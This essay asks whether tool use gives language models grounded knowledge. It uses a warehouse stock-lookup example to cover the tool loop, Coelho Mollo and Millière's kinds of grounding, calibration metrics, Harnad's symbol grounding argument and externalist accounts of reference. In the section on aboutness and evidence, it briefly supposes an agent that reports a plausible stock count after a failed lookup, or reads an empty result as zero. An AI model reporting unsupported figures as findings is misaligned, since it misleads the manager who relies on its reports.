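# Does acting through tools give language models grounded knowledge of the world?

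## What happens when a language model uses a tool, and what could "grounded" mean?

A language model is a neural network that by itself only produces text. Tool use connects the model to other software, so that it can search the web, query a database, run a program or operate a computer. The results are added to the text from which the model continues. In philosophy and cognitive science, the "grounding" of a word or thought is roughly whatever connects it to the world. Philosophers have long doubted that a system trained only on text has such a connection. Tools might provide one, but whether they do depends on what a tool call consists of and which of several meanings of "grounded" is intended.

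### The tool loop

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes a language model as a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It appends a likely token, then repeats the process on the longer text. The network's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine these probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across a vast body of text and code. In posttraining, they adjust the weights further, using example conversations and human rankings of responses, so that the model follows instructions instead of merely continuing the text it receives.

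Now suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent how many of part 4471, a steel hinge, are in stock. An agent here is a language model run in a loop towards a goal, and the word implies nothing about having a mind. The training data almost certainly lack this number, and any number in them would be out of date. So the agent needs a tool:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the manager's question together with a description of each available tool. One of these is a stock lookup that takes a part number.
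2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that contains the name of the lookup and the argument "4471".
3. The harness recognises the call and runs the lookup on the warehouse database.
4. The harness adds the reply, called the observation, to all the text so far and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model continues from there. It writes either another call or an answer for the manager, and an answer ends the loop.

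Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in its guide *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of the tool and the result of the call, but never the tool's code. OpenAI's coding agent works the same way. In an example from Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the model requests a file's contents, and the surrounding software (the harness) runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt for the next round. An agent might repeat this loop hundreds of times before it replies to the user. In late 2026, the strongest models often use such loops to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

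So the model's only contact with the warehouse is a string of characters. This tells us little about whether its answer is grounded, since the manager would also learn the count by reading characters off a screen. Any connection between the agent's answer and the hinges on the shelf depends on the database, the harness and that string, and a fault in any of them can break it.

The same call can produce different observations. In the good case, the observation is "on hand: 212", and there are 212 hinges. If the database is down, the observation is an error message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag that the harness sets for this case, alongside a description of what went wrong. *Errors*, a documentation page for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to tools, separates tool errors from protocol errors. Tool errors are returned inside a technically successful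 reply so that the model can read them and recover, while protocol errors never reach the model.

A reply of "status: ok" with no count in it can be hard to recognize as a failure. Nothing marks it as an error, and it is well formed, because the content of a result is optional in Anthropic's format. An empty success is the expected reply to a command to delete a file, but it is a failure if the call asked for a number. Detecting that failure takes some grasp of what the call was for, either by the model or by a programmer who has added a check to the harness.

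### What a result changes in the model

When the tool returns "212", the model's weights don't change. The number is added to the current text, where it influences the next tokens. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that language models are stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software supplies it again. A harness can save the count to a file and load it later, which gives the agent a kind of memory, but the network hasn't learned anything about hinges.

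Unlike reading a tool's output, training on tool use changes a model's weights. Anthropic reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and that the model therefore calls them more reliably and recovers better from errors. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare a model that is only instructed to use tools with one trained to use them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Such training mostly instils habits, such as when to search or what to do after an error, and seldom particular facts such as a stock count. The difference between training and a single observation also matters for philosophy, because some theories, including one that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, make meaning depend on a history of selection, which a single observation does not provide.

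### Tools that sense, change and check

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its arguments. It sorts tools into perception, action and computation. For questions about grounding, it helps to divide them slightly differently, into tools that sense, such as the stock lookup; tools that change something, such as one that orders 500 more hinges; and tools that check, such as a program that compares a draft order with the catalogue and refuses an unknown part number. One piece of software may do several of these jobs. Wang and colleagues give the example of SQL, the standard language for databases, in which one command reads a record and another alters it.

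A sensing tool lets the state of the warehouse affect the text the model reads, whereas an ordering tool lets the model affect the warehouse. The observation that follows an order is often only an acknowledgement. "Order accepted" is evidence that the supplier's system took the order, but the agent has to check the warehouse again to find out whether the hinges have arrived.

Even the label that identifies a tool's kind to the harness may be false. The Model Context Protocol lets whoever supplies a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, and treats an unlabeled tool as destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that these labels are only hints, since a supplier can declare a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

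Xuan and colleagues make another distinction, between evidence tools such as web search, whose results are open-ended and noisy, and verification tools such as a code interpreter, which give fixed, structured feedback. They count API queries as evidence tools and SQL as a verification tool. The hinge example doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the same count of 212 could come from an API query or from SQL. A better test is whether the tool can reject what the model submits. By that test the stock lookup is an evidence tool however the harness fetches the number, since it returns 212 whatever the model was about to answer. Even a tool that passes this test can miss errors, since a code interpreter rejects a program that crashes but runs one that multiplies 212 by the wrong price.

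### Five meanings of "grounding"

Engineers often use "grounding" to mean the loop of acting and receiving feedback. Sumers and colleagues, for instance, apply the term to any procedure that carries out an external action and brings the feedback into the agent's working memory as text. In this sense, every tool call grounds the model by definition.

The philosophical dispute concerns something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five notions that the literature tends to run together. With the hinge in place of their own examples, they are:

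- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about: "part 4471" to the hinges on the shelf.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sensory and motor representations inside the same system, such as the look of a hinge or the feel of one turning.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words. A hinge is a piece of hardware, and doors have them.
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they mean the same thing, for example that "in stock" covers hinges on the shelf and excludes those on order.
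- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched a base of medical rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections.

The stock lookup provides epistemic grounding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding bears on whether a model's words have meaning of their own, rather than meaning supplied by human readers. They argue by ruling out the other kinds. Sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad proposed when he posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, ties one representation to another without explaining how the sensory one connects to the world. Relational grounding also only links representations to each other. A database consists of more symbols, so appealing to it postpones the question of how symbols connect to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, denies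 that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved the problem but agrees that it concerns reference.

The elimination seems right for the database. The row "4471: 212" is about hinges because people in the warehouse gave hinges that number and then counted them. A tool that returns the row passes on symbols that already have a referent. Whether anything inside the model then comes to be about hinges is a further question, and it isn't obvious which thing to ask about. In a 2026 post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what carries the content in an agent with tools and memory: the base model, the temporary state of the whole assembly, or the loop as it runs over time. They also stress that a system's internal states can have content even if the system has no mind and understands nothing.

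### Aboutness, evidence and answerability

Reference doesn't require truth, since a false rumour about Paris is still about Paris. Someone who gives an agent a stock lookup usually wants more than reference, so it helps to separate three questions. The first is what the agent's words are about. The second is what evidence supports its claim. The third is whether its belief answers to the world, meaning that how things are makes the belief correct or incorrect, and that the agent revises it when it turns out to be wrong. "Belief" here means whatever state of the agent its statements and later actions depend on.

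The hinge example shows that a claim can be about something without being supported, assuming for the sake of argument that the model's words refer. If the observation is "on hand: 212" and the agent reports 212, its claim is about the hinges and has good support. If the lookup fails with an error and the agent reports 212 anyway because the number seems plausible, the claim is still about the hinges but has no support. If there happen to be 212 on the shelf, it is true by luck. After "status: ok" with no data, an agent might treat the missing number as zero and report that there are none in stock, which is also an unsupported claim about the hinges. If it instead reported that the lookup went through but returned no count, it would be making a well-supported claim about the lookup.

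Evidence can also be sound but about the wrong thing. If the model writes 4417 in its call instead of 4471, the database may return an accurate count of brackets when the manager asked about something else.

Or suppose the record was right on Monday, but a driver took twelve hinges on Tuesday without logging them. The agent's answer of "212" still has decent support, but it is false because the shelf now holds only 200. If a storeman then writes that he has counted 200, an agent that corrects its answer responds to the world in a way that an agent repeating the database figure doesn't, even though their answers were equally well supported an hour earlier.

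A deeper difficulty is explaining why "212" is a mistake at all. Millière and Buckner note that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, and that causation alone doesn't make this possible. In their example, a state in a frog's brain is usually triggered by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state is simply about whatever triggers it, then it is about flies-or-bees and is never in error. Similarly, the database row caused the agent to write "212", and as a copy of the row, "212" is correct. Something further has to make it a claim about hinges before a dozen uncounted hinges can make it false.

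### Measuring confidence

Support and answerability are hard to measure directly, so researchers often measure calibration instead, which is how well an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adopts the definition that a model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers to which it gives confidence $p$ are correct. The confidence may be a probability taken from the network's token predictions or a figure the model writes when asked. The two can disagree, and users generally see only the written figure.

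Suppose an agent answers ten stock questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups $b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size $n_b$ out of $N$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

With only one group, the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

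AUROC measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. An agent that states 90% every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

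Suppose the agent now has a search tool and gets eight of ten questions right, stating 99% confidence each time. The table compares this with two other ways of answering ten questions.

| Ten answers | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90%, no search | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All at 99%, with search | 8 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
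| All at 60% | 6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Six at 95% (five right), four at 60% (one right) | 6 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

With search, the ECE falls to 0.19 and the Brier score improves because more answers are right. A manager who relies on the agent will therefore see fewer errors, but the agent will be more confident in them than it was without search. For this reason, Xuan and colleagues report the mean confidence in wrong answers. They compute it only over questions that the model got wrong in every condition, with and without tools, so that they compare the conditions on the same questions.

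The agent that always states 60% has a perfect ECE, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong. It could earn that score without consulting any records, as long as six in ten of its guesses were right, so good calibration doesn't prove evidential support. The Brier score also rewards confidence that helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which is why the agent in the last row has a better Brier score despite a worse ECE. AUROC measures this separation but not whether the confidence levels are accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC.

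All of these measures were built for single answers, but an agent takes many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that calibration at each step does not imply calibration over the whole run, because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output and errors therefore tend to occur together. An agent might be 90% confident at each of ten steps and right nine times in ten at each. With those same figures, it would get all ten steps right in about 35% of runs if its errors were independent, but in 90% of runs if every failure began with a misread part number that made all ten steps wrong.

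## Would Harnad count a tool call as contact with the world?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem, holds that language models have no grounding. By grounding he means a connection between a word and the things it refers to. He thinks a system acquires that connection by acting on things and learning to tell one kind from another. A tool call is an action of sorts, and something outside the model responds to it, so agents look like a harder case for his view than chatbots.

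### The way out of the dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not only to the people who read them. A computer manipulates symbols by their shapes, so it can follow every rule correctly without using their meanings. Harnad compares this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each character leads only to more characters. Someone learning Chinese as a second language might manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they already have a language and know a good deal about the world, but Harnad thinks someone learning it as a first language could never get started. He adds in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature, including computer programs, which is close to what a language model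 is given in pretraining.

His solution starts with perception, before language. When you look at a horse, your brain forms what Harnad calls an iconic representation, an inner copy of the shape the horse projects onto your retina. Icons let you judge how alike two animals are, but they aren't enough to identify a horse, because icons of horses blend gradually into those of mules and donkeys. To identify one, you need a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything you might confuse with them. People learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad suggests that a neural network could do the same if it received feedback on its answers.

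The name of such a category is an elementary symbol, and these symbols can be combined. If you can recognise horses and stripes, the description "horse with stripes" lets you identify a zebra the first time you see one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". A whole system passes Harnad's behavioural test if it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to.

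Harnad also considered the shortcut of building the symbol system first and connecting it to cameras and other devices afterwards. He thought this trivialised the problem, because most of the difficulty lies in picking out the right things in the world. A harness that connects a finished language model to outside software looks like the same shortcut. But Harnad presented grounding as a problem for explaining the mind, and saw no reason to demand it of a program that does its job without it. The warehouse manager can therefore rely on the stock lookup whether or not it counts as contact with the world.

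Harnad doesn't explain what makes gold the thing people are trying to pick out with the word "gold", and this gap matters for later theories. He allows that people might first have applied the word to fool's gold and later found better features for identifying gold, and he says "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. But a detector responds to anything with the features it detects, just as the frog's brain state responds to bees as well as flies. Harnad's answer therefore assumes that people already had gold in mind as their target.

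### Learning a language from a thousand words

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A machine passes T2 if nobody can tell its verbal abilities from those of a normal human being. To pass T3, it must also match people's bodily abilities to deal with the things they talk about, and its verbal abilities must rest on these. He classes language models as T2 systems. In 1990 he largely set movement aside, but he now calls it critical to grounding.

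Harnad takes categorising to be a matter of doing the right thing with the right kind of thing. In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with GPT-4, he imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway has to try them, suffer the consequences, and gradually learn which features go with the edible kinds, which is direct grounding. If someone who already knew the difference arrived and described it, the castaway could learn it that way instead, which is indirect grounding. But the description would help only if the castaway already knew what its words referred to.

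Indirect grounding works only if the words in a definition are already grounded, so some words must be learned from direct experience. To find the smallest number needed, Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. For example, a three-word dictionary might define "hot" as the opposite of cold, "cold" as the opposite of hot, and "lukewarm" as between hot and cold. Someone who has learned "hot" by touching things can learn the other two from their definitions, and starting from "cold" works too. In graph theory, the task is to find the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no loops.

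For a full dictionary, the smallest set has roughly 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size will do. All of them lie within a "kernel" of about a tenth of the dictionary, the words left after removing every word that the remaining ones can define. Words in the kernel tend to be more frequent than others, and children tend to learn them earlier. Lexicographers write for adults, and Harnad expects children to need far more direct learning than the minimum of grounding 1,000 words and then reading definitions of the rest.

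The teacher need not be grounded, since people learn new words from textbooks, which are not grounded. So on Harnad's account, a language model can ground a new word for a person while its own words remain ungrounded.

### Cheating or circumventing?

Harnad now says that language models are "cheating" on the Turing test. They have absorbed so much text by people whose words are grounded that they can recombine it into sentences that sound as if the speaker understands them. He compares this to taking an exam with a superhuman supply of crib notes. In his view, models can't even ground words indirectly, through definitions, because they have no directly grounded words for the definitions to build on.

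Harnad was responding to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which argues that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. The paper compares two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the human route, a person consults written content and interprets it, and can also experience the world directly. On the model's route, which has no counterpart to direct experience, a person writes a prompt, the model produces output, and a person interprets the output.

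They call an answer sound if every proposition a reader takes from it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable content. With $h$ standing for the person's situation and question, the condition is

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

A model that lists light and carbon dioxide as the inputs to photosynthesis gives a sound answer, even though it leaves out water. If it adds soil, the answer is a hallucination. Answers are judged against human content rather than the world itself, so an answer can be sound and false. If the warehouse record is the reliable content and it still reads 212 after a driver has taken twelve hinges, an agent that reports 212 gives a sound answer that is false.

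In a brief discussion of tools, Floridi and colleagues argue that the results of searches, programs and database queries "are still content", which gives a model more to consult without giving it access to the world. Adding more steps doesn't help, because "iterating ungrounded steps does not yield grounding." This argument is persuasive for a stock record that somebody typed in, but less so for a reading from a thermometer in the warehouse. Their framework defines content as human-authored text, but nobody wrote the number that the thermometer returns. People chose the scale and format, and the temperature determined the reading.

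Harnad agrees with them that models learn from text about the world and therefore lack grounding. He rejects the word "circumvent" because he thinks models are exploiting work that people have done, rather than finding another way to do it. He also thinks their account of experience is too limited, because grounding requires the ability to do things with objects, not just to receive inputs and name them.

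Their deeper disagreement is about robots. Floridi and colleagues argue that a present-day robot only processes representations of sensor data and lacks the kind of experience people have, though they leave open whether some future coupling of sensing and movement could be enough for grounding. For Harnad, any robot that passed T3 would be grounded. His position seems easier to defend here, because the human eye also turns light into signals, and those who deny that a camera's signals could do the same job need to explain the difference.

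### A stock query and a robot arm

Harnad's criterion is trial and error on the things themselves, with corrective feedback. Applying it to tools goes beyond what he says, but the stock query is an easy case. The agent sends "4471" and reads "212" without ever having to tell a hinge from a bracket. If it types 4417 by mistake and somebody corrects it, the correction is about a number in a call. Thousands of such queries might make it very good at querying without teaching it any feature it could use to pick a hinge out of a box. On Harnad's account, the agent has looked something up in a dictionary that is kept up to date. The same "212" is grounded for the manager, because the manager can recognise hinges.

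Now suppose the agent controls a robot arm that sorts parts into bins. If a bracket goes into the hinge bin, the assembly line jams. A controller that learned from such failures to pick out hinges would have done roughly what the castaway does with mushrooms. But if the language model only calls the arm as a tool and reads "picked: 1", the learning happened in the controller. Harnad considers a similar hybrid of a grounded robot and a language model, and concludes that all the grounding would be in the robot, which could consult the model as it might an encyclopedia. He would also call sorting hinges a "toy" capacity, because T3 requires the whole range of human abilities for a lifetime.

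It is less clear what Harnad would accept as a grounded language model. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) wrote that a model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it". It would have to learn to recognise and handle the referents of a minimal set of words, and approach human scale. In *Language writ large*, he rejected the idea of grounding a model by giving it a camera, wheels and arms. The two statements are compatible if the order of learning is what matters, so that a robot must ground its categories one by one from the bottom up and can't start with a vocabulary and add sensors later.

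Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagreed when Harnad presented this argument at Bengio's institute. According to Harnad, Bengio said that models have "another kind" of understanding, and that the methods behind them can extend to sensing and probably to movement. Harnad mainly answers that nobody has explained how a grounded vocabulary and a much larger ungrounded one would connect in one system. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that a network trained first on text could never ground its words later by acting.

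### Could "file" be grounded while "apple" is not?

Editing a file is a harder case because the agent is acting on the thing it is talking about, whereas the number 212 stood for hinges somewhere else. Suppose the manager wants a warning whenever fewer than 50 hinges are left. The agent changes a line in the stock program's settings file and starts the program, which fails because the agent left out a comma. The agent adds the comma and the program runs. When the agent then tries to save a change to a second file, it gets an error because that file is read-only, so it works on a copy instead.

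This seems to meet Harnad's criterion. The agent handles files rightly or wrongly, and the consequences correct it. It can discriminate, identify and describe them, as his 1990 test requires. The learning can also last beyond the session. When developers train a model on coding tasks by reinforcement learning, the success or failure of its programs changes its weights. In a 2023 study, Carta and colleagues trained language models this way in interactive environments. Floridi and colleagues, discussing that study, accept that such systems match language to action better in limited domains, but deny that this amounts to grounding.

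We have to reconstruct Harnad's possible replies from what he says on other subjects. He might say that a file is made of symbols, so linking "file" to files only links symbols to symbols. The footnote about Chinese literature suggests this reply, since it lists programs among the things that wouldn't help. But the footnote is about someone who has only the text of the programs, whereas an agent can run them and find out whether they work. Besides, some words refer to symbols. Children learn what "comma" refers to by reading and writing commas, and the word is no less grounded because a comma is a symbol.

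He could instead treat the computer as a virtual world. In *Artificial Life*, Harnad (1994) argued that a purely computational organism is only a symbol system that people can interpret as if it were alive. Replying to other researchers in *Harnad responds*, he dismissed a robotic Turing test run in simulation as "a symbols-only oracle". The objection works for apples, since a simulated apple isn't an apple, but it doesn't carry over to files, because a file on a disk is a real file. If the agent deletes the only copy of the stock records, the warehouse has lost them.

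The reply best supported by Harnad's writings is that grounding has to be analog. In *Vector Grounding?*, he says that escaping the circle of symbols takes a direct analog connection between the words in a speaker's head and the things they refer to. A file reaches the model as tokens, whose shapes are arbitrary. The analog requirement therefore excludes files, but only by adding a condition to trial and error with feedback. The condition makes sense for apples, because something has to turn an apple into a signal and find the relevant features in it. But a file's contents are discrete characters that software can copy exactly, and it's hard to see what an analog link would add.

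Harnad might do better to concede that tool use grounds words such as "file", "folder" and "read-only" for the agent, but argue that they are a tiny part of its vocabulary and can't be used to define the rest. Minimal sets draw on the words that children learn earliest, and nobody could define "apple" or "wet" using only terms for software. "Hinge" would be as ungrounded as before. He would have to give up his claim in *Language writ large* that models lack grounding "completely, not partially", but not much else. Even in office work, the agent's grounding would be limited. It can discover by trial and error that an invoice file won't open, but no operation on the file will reveal whether the hinges on the invoice ever arrived.

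Formal mathematics is a separate case. Harnad accepts that its symbols get their meaning from use and need no referents. He also accepts that a proof holds because of its form, whatever anyone takes it to be about. A call to a proof checker can therefore verify a result without raising the grounding problem.

### How much depends on the senses?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defend a conclusion close to Harnad's with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't observe the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will reply, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. It manages small talk, but then the islander reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender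 and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has never learned what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

This has held up poorly as a prediction about performance, since current models readily give sensible advice on new practical problems. The claim about reference still stands, because a system could give good advice without knowing what its words refer to. Harnad already accepts that ungrounded systems can inform grounded people. Giving the octopus a tool wouldn't do much to teach it what its words refer to. If it could query a device on the island that counts coconuts, it would report their number correctly but still couldn't tell a coconut from a rock.

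In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) argues that there could be a "pure thinker" with no senses, which might still think about mathematics, for example. If so, a model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think. Harnad can accept much of this, since he already exempts formal mathematics, and thinking about numbers wouldn't enable a pure thinker to recognise an apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière challenge Harnad more directly by denying that reference requires a body. Enactivists think even a robot's body wouldn't be enough, because it isn't alive.

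Research on people shows how much they can learn through indirect grounding. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study in which Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. Sighted participants agreed with each other more than blind participants did about an object's usual colour. But both groups gave similar answers when asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, rating fruit and fire engines as more consistent than books or trousers. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black, and explained that black would absorb heat.

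Harnad replies that blind people understand such descriptions because they have grounded enough other words through the senses they do have, as Helen Keller did through touch and movement. His reply fits the findings, but it also means they can't settle what a text-only model understands, because a blind person starts with grounded words and Harnad thinks the model has none. Trott also points out that much of ordinary speech is abstract, citing Lupyan and Winter's estimate that a five-word utterance has a 95% chance of containing a word as abstract as "freedom". Harnad would expect people to learn such words from definitions, though it isn't obvious that definitions alone could teach anyone the meaning of "fun".

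Xu and colleagues (2025) tested sensory knowledge more directly by comparing models with people in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked OpenAI and Google models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation to rate about 4,440 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. The ratings covered the senses through which people experience a thing, the parts of the body they use to act on it, and non-sensory qualities such as emotional tone. The models resembled people most on the non-sensory qualities, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

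Harnad would expect this ordering, but the study measured similarity to human ratings, which isn't the same as grounding. A robot with wheels might be grounded and still rate "kick" very differently from a person. The study also didn't test what tools would add. A model with web search could match the human ratings by looking them up, without getting any better at recognising a kick.

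## Do a model's words already refer to things without tools?

Harnad ties reference to the ability to recognise and handle what a word refers to. But most people can talk about enriched uranium even though they couldn't identify it if they saw it. Many philosophers of language conclude that what a word refers to depends less on the speaker's abilities than on the word's history. If so, a model's words may already refer to things without tools.

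### Names and the chain of use

On an account that Saul Kripke and others developed in the 1970s, someone names a thing, and later speakers learn the name from earlier ones. The name refers to the thing originally named, even if a speaker knows almost nothing about it. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply externalism to language models. In one of their examples, a friend called Luke texts you that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved that, so Luke's claim is false, but it still refers to Peano, even if Luke got the name from one unreliable web page and knows nothing else about him. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand wouldn't be referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's output is more like Luke's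 message, because the model learned from text that already had a history of referring to Peano.

Koch reaches a similar conclusion in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, while assuming that models have no mental states like ours. He considers only semantic reference, which is what a word itself refers to, and not what a speaker intends to refer to by using it. He argues that training passes on to models the reference of names and of terms such as "water", which people apply to whatever is the same kind of stuff as certain samples.

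Kripke added a condition that models may not meet. Whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't describe it, and they leave open whether models have it. Koch argues that a model could have any intention that reference requires.

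The chain can also run through a user's question or a tool result. "Part 4471" probably never occurs in the training data as a name for a steel hinge, but the agent picks up that use from the warehouse manager's question. If the stock lookup returns the name of a supplier that the model has never encountered, the agent can then refer to that supplier, much as the manager could after reading the name in a letter. So on an externalist view, tools can give an agent new names, although its other words already referred to things without them.

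Names that an agent invents are harder to explain. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explore the idea that a model is like a photocopier, whose copies mean something only because the originals did. They argue that even new sentences can inherit meaning in this way. A program that only swapped names might turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful. But a name that a model makes up for something new has no original to inherit meaning from. Coding agents routinely invent such names, for example when they create a file, call it "reorder_draft" and go on referring to it by that name. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this problem would disappear if models had beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers hold that anything has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them explains its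 behaviour well, and on that view models may have them.

### How many words have such a chain?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the externalist argument covers only a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names. They say the chain for "democracy" or "love" starts with concepts, not with an object or event. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a model has no particular location. They also object that models process tokens, which often aren't words. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it's doubtful that "lessness" has a history of referring to anything.

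The point about tokens seems weak, since individual printed letters don't refer to anything either, but printed words do. The other points limit the argument, though perhaps less for agents than for chatbots. Agents often use tools to find out about a particular part, customer or file, and names for particular things are the cases Baggio and Murphy are most willing to concede. Even "here" may have a referent when an agent working in one folder reports that there are no invoices here.

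Later in the same paper, they go further and deny that words refer at all, arguing that only people do. This is hard to reconcile with their reason for caring about the question. If "Peano" in a model-written biography refers to nobody, then the claim that he taught in Bologna isn't false, and there would be no point in checking the biography for errors. They suggest that the characters a model plays might count as members of our linguistic community even if the model doesn't.

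### Selection and the possibility of error

Coelho Mollo and Millière (final version February 2026) start from a model's internal states rather than from the history of names. They hold that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

They think models easily meet the first condition. People write about the world they live in, so the patterns in their writing carry information about it. A model gets all of this information second-hand, but so do most people when they learn about enriched uranium.

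The second condition is meant to explain how a state can be wrong. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning, but one that pumps quietly isn't. Similarly, the frog's brain state responds to both flies and bees, but if catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive, the state is about flies and is wrong when a bee triggers it.

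Next-token prediction seems to give a model the wrong kind of function, since success at it depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning for accuracy changes this. In their simplified example, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, such as that Peano taught in Turin (true) or in Bologna (false). Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the true answer more likely and the false one less likely. Over many such pairs, the adjustments favour internal states that help to produce true answers. Training preserves these states because they carry information about the world, so carrying it becomes their function. If the model still places Peano in Bologna, a state with content has malfunctioned.

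The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's words have meaning, since it isn't what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is unrelated to having meaning, and that many simple organisms have states with content. They also accept that if an untrained model's random starting weights happened to match those of a fully trained one, it would give the same answers but its states would represent nothing, because nothing selected them. On their view, a model's behaviour alone can never show that its words refer.

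More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that prediction alone can sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer to things. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode which squares each player holds. When researchers altered one of these states to switch a piece to the other player, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board had helped it predict moves. But a game has fixed rules and a small set of possible positions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

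### Bolted-on tools and trained ones

A text-only model can meet both conditions, and connecting a model to a robot does not always help it meet them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that embodiment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reference. One of their examples is SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model breaks a request into simple steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Its developers did not train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the model's states have the same content they had before it was connected to the robot. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. This training favours states that carry information about the objects the robot has to handle, which may give those states new content.

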